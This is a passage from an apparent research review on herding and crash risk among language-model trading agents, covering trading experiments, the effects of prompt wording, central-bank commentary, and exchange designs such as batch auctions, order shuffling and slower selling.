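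Barton and colleagues counted 3,878 "sell cascades", in which at least ten accounts sold the same token within ten minutes. That threshold is low, since ten accounts are only 0.3% of the active total, and many cascades could occur by chance. Twelve tokens over 21 days give roughly 36,000 ten-minute windows. If half of the 300,000 transactions were sales and agents spread them at random, about 370 windows would contain ten or more sales. If all the trading was in six of the tokens, the number would be about 5,700. Uneven popularity could therefore produce thousands of cascades without any agent responding to another's sale.

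The accounts' holdings also became more alike. The average overlap between two accounts, measured as the number of tokens both held divided by the number at least one held, rose from 0.304 to 0.473. However, the event periodically eliminated the weakest token, which left fewer to choose from. If every account picks three tokens at random, the expected overlap is 0.16 with 12 tokens available and 0.37 with six.

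According to the company, 92.9% of trades took place in five-minute periods in which agents both bought and sold the traded token. But a period with 400 purchases and one sale would count, so the figure doesn't show that buying and selling were balanced.

### What settings and prompts changed

Owners could adjust five settings on a scale from 1 to 5 and write a strategy in their own words. In the first fleet, agents on the lowest activity setting traded in 2.8% of calls and those on the highest in 16.8%. The trade-size setting changed the typical purchase from about 2% of an account's available ether to about 95%.

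Settings also determined much of the risk in the second fleet, where agents could trade with leverage. The median agent chose five times leverage whether the market was calm or volatile. At that level, a 20% move in the wrong direction wipes out the money put up for the trade. The exchange liquidates the position, or closes it by force, when losses approach that point.

Of 205 liquidations, 128 came from agents that followed price trends and had the highest trading-frequency setting. These agents held about 11% of the positions, and about 18% of their positions ended in liquidation, compared with 1.4% of all the others. The 205 liquidations made up 74% of the fleet's gross losses. Risk was therefore concentrated in a combination of settings, not in an agent's place in the queue. In a live market, each liquidation would also have forced a trade that could push the price towards the next agent's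 liquidation point, much as stop-losses do.

The best evidence on prompts comes from tests before the first launch, in which the researchers replayed saved market situations. When they moved a sentence about the 2.3% fee from the eighth paragraph of the prompt to the first, the share of agents that mentioned fees in their reasoning rose from 3% to 74%. Many agents also declined to trade because of the fee, but they did so less often when the prompt presented it beside the tokens' much larger daily price movements.

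A prompt could also set off mass selling and, as in the headline crash, the shared text mattered more than any single agent's order. When the event eliminated a token, its holders received compensation, so keeping the token could be better than selling as its price fell. An early prompt described the price crash first, and test agents placed 4,938 sell orders in three hours. Barton and colleagues rewrote the section to begin with the compensation. The share of money that agents kept invested later rose from 42.9% to 78.0%.

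Asking agents to calculate how far the price was from their liquidation point was less useful. In the second fleet, agents stated this distance in 45% of the turns in which they opened a position. Those positions ended in liquidation 5.8% of the time, compared with 1.2% for the rest. The calculation probably didn't cause the extra liquidations, since agents planning aggressive trades may have been more likely to make it. But it didn't lead them to choose smaller positions.

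The evidence for some claims about settings is weaker. The earlier paper reports that owners who gave concrete instructions made a profit 4.2 times as often as owners who only asked the agent to do well. The later paper gives the same figure but compares them with the median owner. In both comparisons, owners chose their own instructions, so those who wrote concrete ones may have differed in other ways.

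### Copying or a shared screen?

The first fleet's agents exchanged no messages, but every purchase raised the price and trading volume that later agents saw, so the cascades could have come from herding. They could also have come from correlated trading, because the agents shared a model, a prompt template and market data. Barton and colleagues acknowledge that they can't isolate the cause. Counting more cascades wouldn't help, because many agents would buy a rising token under either explanation.

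The second fleet's prompts listed nine markets: the three biggest gainers, the three biggest losers and the three with the most trading. Agents opened 46.5% of their positions in listed markets, compared with the 8.9% expected from random choice. The third-biggest gainer was listed and the fourth was not, and agents chose the third 1.75 times as often, although the two were usually in a similar state. Most accounts were paper accounts and couldn't influence one another through prices, so this is strong evidence that a shared list alone can lead many agents to the same asset.

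On a live market, such a list could also spread herding, because a few early purchases might lift a token into the top three, where every agent would see it. The second fleet's agents already favoured rising markets, which gives early purchases more influence. They opened positions in markets up more than 0.75% over the past hour about 2.5 times as often as those markets were available.

However, agents that share a model don't always make the same trade. The company replayed each saved situation three times and required the models to open a position. Claude Fable 5 changed its choice of market or direction in 35% of the situations, and two Qwen3.7 models changed theirs in 90% to 95%. Copies of one model can spread out widely across the roughly 100 markets available here, but the first fleet had much less room to do so because it had only 12 tokens.

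The company's logs contain the full prompt behind each decision, so a researcher could repeat individual decisions from the hour of the FEET purchases without the price and volume changes that other agents caused. Reconstructing the whole hour would also require recalculating every later price.

The record contains little evidence about the effect of timing alone. The company ran three pairs of identical set-ups, with the two in each pair scheduled 15 minutes apart. In each pair, one set-up made money ($21, $17 and $9) and the other lost money ($88, $38 and $75, respectively). But in another comparison, identical prompts produced results about $3,500 apart, so these differences could easily be due to chance. The two fleets can't be used to compare protocols either, because they also differed in their models, assets and fees.

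### How far trading agents have spread

Large financial firms seem to have been more cautious than the owners of these accounts. The Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, which looks for risks to the UK financial system as a whole, found little evidence that firms used advanced AI in core trading and investment (*Record of the Financial Policy Committee meeting on 27 March 2026*, 2026). One reason was that firms considered such systems too unpredictable and hard to interpret for the potential gains to justify the risks.

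The committee nevertheless expected the risks to grow, possibly quickly. It was concerned that individual firms could find agents worth using even if widespread use made markets more prone to sharp movements. That month, the central bank said it was using scenarios and simulations to test AI risks, with a focus on herding (Insurance Journal, *Bank of England Says It Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System*, 2026).

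A survey by the Bank and the Financial Conduct Authority, published in October 2026, found that 80% of the 105 firms that answered in full had deployed AI agents. Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026) notes that most of these agents supported decisions that people made and carried out. The survey covered financial services in general and included only firms that chose to take part, so the 80% figure doesn't show how many firms let agents trade.

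Jonathan Hall, an external member of the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, told a parliamentary committee in October 2025 that the Bank saw no systemic risk from AI in financial markets at that point (Commons, *BOE Currently Sees No Systemic AI Risk*). In a speech on 11 November 2026, *Principals and Agents* (Bank of England, *Speeches*), he warned that autonomous trading agents could collude, amplify volatility and threaten the supply of willing buyers and sellers, according to Jakubowski (2026) in *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress*. This warning is about what such agents could do, so it doesn't contradict his earlier assessment.

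Practising traders interviewed that month expected to keep their jobs for some time (St. Clair, 2026, *Agentic traders 'a long way off', say their human counterparts*). They called agentic trading "a long way off", citing the danger of rogue agents and the value of human relationships. Traders have an interest in that forecast, but it fits the survey's finding that people still make most of the decisions.

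The 3,505 accounts belonged to users of an experimental cryptocurrency platform, so they don't refute the claim. They traded about $20 million over three weeks, averaging less than $70 per transaction.

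## Which changes to the protocol reduce the risk, and at what cost?

An exchange cannot choose which language models its customers use, but it sets the rules for matching their orders. Researchers have tested few changes to these rules with language models. Binding commitments reduced failures in the bank-run games, but a channel for making promises could also help sellers agree on prices. Most other evidence comes from theory, human markets or simulated traders that follow fixed rules.

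### Gathering orders into batches

Suppose a market maker on a continuous exchange offers shares at $100.05 and news raises their value to $101. Whoever reaches the exchange first can buy at the old price, so trading firms spend heavily to be microseconds faster. In *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race*, Budish, Cramton and Shim (2013) proposed replacing continuous trading with frequent batch auctions, held every second, for example. The version published in 2015 suggests every tenth of a second. Arriving first within an interval brings no advantage in these auctions, so fast traders have to outbid one another for the shares offered at $100.05.

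Market makers that lose less money to faster traders can offer more shares at better prices. Budish and colleagues argued in material sent to the CFTC that this extra depth should make small flash crashes less likely. Their argument concerns conventional algorithms, but depth should matter for language models too, because deeper markets took more agents to crash in the headline simulation.

Batch auctions held every tenth of a second would barely change the information behind a language model's order. If the model takes 30 seconds to answer, 300 auctions pass before its order arrives, so the order reflects an outdated market with or without batching.

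A much longer interval could help with orders that bunch by chance. If all the sales in the headline simulation landed in one four-minute auction and the value traders kept buying throughout, the price would fall only as far as the average selling rate implies. The fall would be about $2.92 with 200 agents, which is not a crash, and $5.83 with 400, which still is. But a long interval would also make agents respond to the same price when they could otherwise have seen one another's trades. This is how ten agents in the linear price model overshot from $90 to $115.

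Batching also delays price discovery, and the evidence on that drawback comes from human markets. Aldridge reviews research on Taiwan's stock exchange, which switched from frequent batch auctions to continuous trading in 2020. Liquidity and price efficiency improved significantly for small and mid-sized companies, while price efficiency improved only marginally for large ones. But faster traders captured more of the gains, and individual investors in smaller stocks lost more. In Europe, regulators found that 99.9% of orders in periodic auctions took their prices from other venues, so those auctions depended on continuous trading for price discovery.

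In Aldridge's model, traders' welfare is 52% higher on an ordinary exchange than in a batch auction, partly because even urgent traders must wait, on average, half the interval between auctions. The ranking does not hold in very thin markets, and the model leaves out the benefit of ending the race for speed.

### Batching with Claude

*The Market Is the Reward* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2026) compared batch and continuous trading using forecasts from language models. The traders bet on whether datasets would come out within 12 days. Twenty traders had agents, and ten slow traders followed fixed rules and acted in 30% of steps. Under continuous trading, the agents acted before the slow traders in each step. Under batch trading, everyone's orders cleared at a single price.

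The researchers first used only rule-based agents. Batching turned the slow traders' average result from a loss of 3.4 into a gain of 9.2, but made no difference when the market contained only agents. They then had Claude Sonnet and Claude Haiku 4.5 read invented news and forecast each outcome. Batching improved the market's overall score, which rewards accurate prices and penalises wrongly settled bets, in all six simulated markets, but the slow traders earned 0.83 less on average with batching. Chen and colleagues attribute this to Claude's more moderate forecasts, which meant the agents no longer traded far ahead of the slow traders.

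The program collected Claude's forecasts once and reused them under both rules. This removed random differences between the runs, but it also meant that Claude never reacted to a price. The test therefore shows how batching combines existing forecasts, but not whether batching makes language models herd or overshoot.

When Chupilkin let models respond to each market form, only Claude did better in the double auction than in the call market, so batching orders may help some models and hurt others.

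### Shuffling the queue

A venue can also keep trading in turn but randomize the order. In the cascade model from the theory section, the first two of ten traders determine the outcome. If the venue reshuffles the order every round, each trader has a one in five chance of being among those two. Over many rounds, all ten have equal influence, and the concentration measure C, calculated by agent, falls from 0.50 to 0.10. Within any one round, C remains 0.50 because two traders still determine the outcome.

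Random order and a single price also treat traders in the same round differently. In the earlier example of a cryptocurrency pool, the first of ten buyers received 990 tokens and the last received 834. Shuffling the order gives each agent an average of 909 tokens over many rounds, but the gap between the first and last buyer remains in every round. A batch auction that charged all ten the same price would give each agent 909 tokens every time.

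The case for shuffling is strongest in a market where someone controls the order of trades. On the Ethereum blockchain, as Aldridge describes, a "block builder" arranges each 12-second batch of transactions, and trades with a pool then execute one by one. A builder who sees a customer's purchase coming can buy first, let the customer push the price up, and sell immediately afterwards. Only one of the six possible orders of these three transactions produces this attack. But a trader could counter shuffling by submitting many copies of an order. If one of ten traders submits ten copies and the rest submit one each, that trader's chance of going first rises from 10% to 53%.

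Shuffling also gives up the benefits of a chosen order, such as letting the least accurate traders go first. Hiding the first few choices, as the cascade theorists suggested, would reduce the concentration within a round more than shuffling would.

Several experiments with language models used a random order, but none compared it with a fixed one. *Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?* (2026) comes closest, reporting better outcomes when agents used established matching rules than when they negotiated freely. One of those rules, random serial dictatorship, lets participants choose in random order. However, that market had no prices, and the matching rules differed from free negotiation in much more than the order.

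### Selling more slowly

In the main simulation, which used decisions measured from language models, splitting sales and varying decision times prevented crashes only when there were few enough agents. Kohli (2026), in *Decorrelating the Advice Layer*, studied a slower kind of crash, in which automated advisers manage the savings of many clients. These advisers follow fixed rules and are not language models, but measurements of real language models determine how closely their views agree.

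Each adviser forms views on 20 stocks, checks its client's risk every day and trades at once. Half the advisers have a volatility target, which reduces the client's shareholdings when prices swing more. Thirty per cent have a drawdown rule, which halves the client's shareholdings when the portfolio falls more than 15% below its peak.

Kohli built the price histories from 8,312 days of returns on large US companies between 1990 and 2022. In the baseline, advisers manage an assumed 5% of the market. One model provider serves 80.5% of clients, matching its share of chatbot use in September 2026. Views common to all providers account for 48% of the variation in their views, a figure from Ross and colleagues' trading experiments. Clients' portfolios turn over at about 100% a year, compared with 75% for ordinary households.

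The main outcome is the tail loss, the five-day fall in the share index due to the advisers' trading that is exceeded only 1% of the time. It was 0.62% when advisers managed 1% of the market, 1.41% at 5% and 2.16% at 15%. Each figure comes from three runs, and another set of baseline runs gave 1.95%, so the exact levels are uncertain. The tail loss was 1.5 to 1.9 times as large under continuous advice as when advisers with the same views reviewed clients monthly on staggered dates.

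### How sales multiply

A fall in price makes advisers sell, and their sales cause a further fall. If each fall leads to another κ times as large, the total is

total fall = first fall × (1 + κ + κ² + ...) = first fall / (1 − κ).

With κ = 0.5, a fall of 2% causes another of 1%, then 0.5%, and so on, for a total of 4%. With κ = 0.8 the total is 10%, and once κ reaches 1 the selling never dies out. Kohli calculates κ as

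κ = π × ε × α × λ/D,

where α is the advisers' share of the market, π is the fraction of their money that follows the selling rule, ε is how much that money sells per unit fall in price, and λ/D is the price impact of a unit of sales. Doubling the advisers' share therefore doubles κ.

This formula assumes that price impact is linear. The full simulation uses a square-root rule, under which four times the sales move the price only twice as far, so the selling dies out instead of escalating. Even with linear impact and selling rules for every adviser, the estimated κ reached only 0.06, which makes the total fall about 6% larger than the initial one. Kohli's index also forecast tail losses equally well with and without the multiplier. The damage in the simulation therefore seems to come mostly from advisers selling in response to the same signal, and less from their reactions to one another's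 sales. But κ rises when markets become volatile, so an average may understate it during a crash.

In the simple theory, spreading a sale over several days makes volatility targets react much less, but it does little to reduce the loss that drawdown rules respond to. Suppose the advisers' sales lower the index by 5%. A volatility estimate depends on squared price changes, so one fall of 5% adds 25 to it, while five falls of 1% add only 5. The total loss is still 5% if the price doesn't recover between sales, so drawdown rules react just as much. If the price does recover, at Kohli's baseline rate of 5% a day, spreading the sale over five days makes the fall only about 10% smaller.

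The full simulation reversed the first two predictions. When every adviser had a volatility target, selling over five days reduced the tail loss by 19%, while giving advisers different settings reduced it by 65%. When every adviser had a drawdown rule, slower selling reduced the loss by 34% and different settings reduced it by 8%, though the 8% could be due to chance. Volatility targets mostly respond to price swings that the advisers did not cause, so slower selling cannot reduce those swings. Drawdown rules trigger large sales, and spreading those out gives buyers time to return.

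### Why more varied opinions did not help

Kohli tested each remedy against the baseline in simulations with the same clients and price histories. The last column shows the change in clients' annual return after adjusting for risk and trading costs.

| Change | Tail loss | Clients' adjusted return, percentage points a year |
|---|---|---|
| Ten equal model providers | 0% (±5) | +0.03 (±0.22) |
| Views twice as personal to the client | +6% (±3) | +0.41 (±0.13) |
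| Random noise in each view, strongest setting | +12% (±4) | −2.26 (±0.26) |
| Sales spread over five days | −24% (±6) | +0.40 (±0.13) |
| Sales spread over ten days | −36% (±10) | +0.54 (±0.53) |
| Different risk settings for each adviser | −52% (±6) | −0.02 (±0.28) |
| Tightest limit on advisers' daily trading | −59% (±8) | +0.58 (±1.12) |
| Five-day sales, different settings and a looser limit | −63% (±4) | +0.36 (±0.34) |

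Ten equal providers would make opinions somewhat more independent. Kohli calculates that the advisers' combined views vary as much as those of 2.0 independent investors, however many clients they serve. By the same formula, ten equal providers would raise that number to about 3.1. But these views mostly lead advisers to sell one stock and buy another, which causes little net selling. The risk rules make advisers sell all their stocks at once, whichever provider supplied the opinions.

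The result depends on how strongly opinions affect portfolios in the model. In the baseline, they shift portfolios only slightly from each client's long-term mix, whereas the language models in the headline simulation often sold everything. Diversity did matter when Kohli fed a false pessimistic signal to one provider's advisers. The index fell by 1.05% when that provider served 80% of clients and by 0.19% when it served 10%. When every provider received the signal, the index fell by about 1.2% regardless of diversity. Combining the three automation changes reduced this fall to 0.64%.

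The cost of slower selling may also be higher than the table shows. Clients gained on average because smaller daily sales got better prices, but the gain was not reliable when Kohli varied the assumptions. An adviser that sells at once while others take five days gets a better price, so platforms would probably need a common rule to stop advisers from selling faster than the rest. The tightest trading limit applied on 54% of days, so it would be part of ordinary trading instead of an emergency measure. In the combination, the looser limit applied on only 0.7% of days.

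Kohli also replayed real crashes with advisers managing 10% of the market. The advisers deepened the 2020 fall by 8.6 percentage points, or by 2.5 (±2.6) with the combined changes. In 2008 they reduced the maximum fall by 1.5 points, because they sold early and bought some shares back before the market reached its low. Slowing automated sales therefore matters most in fast crashes.

### Orders that arrive together

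*The Design and Regulation of Exchanges* (2022) notes that real exchanges put orders in a queue one by one, even when they arrive at the same time. The mathematical model of an exchange in *Formalization of Automated Trading Systems in a Concurrent Linear Framework* (2019) also processes orders from a queue, but it adds them to the queue in an arbitrary order.

Inverso, Tuosto and Žunić (2026), in *Fundamental Market Design as a Layer of AI-Agent Alignment*, start from the fact that many orders are concurrent. They propose that a venue let independent trades proceed in parallel and impose a sequence only where priority or stability requires one. They describe orders as resources that react with one another. A compatible buyer and seller produce a trade, a more competitive order blocks a less competitive match, and unmatched orders remain for the next step. They argue that continuous order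 books make speed too important and that batch auctions give up some continuity in price discovery. Their paper proposes a research direction but doesn't include a finished trading rule or an experiment.

If the three sellers from the first section all see the $99 bid and offer their shares simultaneously at such a venue, their orders tie, and the venue has to decide who gets which bid. Picking one seller to go first brings back the queue. Dividing every bid equally gives each seller an average of $96.67 a share, and setting a single price gives each $94. Concurrent processing can make the prices fairer, but in all three cases the agents still sell all thirty shares, because they decided to sell before the venue processed their orders.

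When agents react to one another, it matters most whether they see earlier trades before they decide. If B and C would hold after seeing A's sale, the market needs a pause between that sale and their decisions, and faster parallel processing does not provide one. If B and C are stop-loss sellers, their orders do not exist until A's sale has lowered the price, so the venue has no orders to process in parallel and the chain of sales continues as before.

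The proposal would make more difference to orders that conflict by accident. In the five-stock simulation by Steinbacher and colleagues, the sequence in which orders were submitted had no effect, and the bias arose only when purchases in different stocks drew on the same cash. A concurrent venue could clear unrelated trades in parallel but would still need a rule for an account that can afford either of two purchases but not both.

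Arrival times also don't reliably show which language-model orders are concurrent, because two orders that arrive three minutes apart may come from agents that read the market at the same moment. A venue could ask each agent to report which market state it used and group orders from the same state. In the headline simulation, that would put the whole first wave of sales into one four-minute batch, with the same delay and dependence on patient buyers as a long batch auction. Agents might also misreport the state if an older one gave them a better place in the queue.
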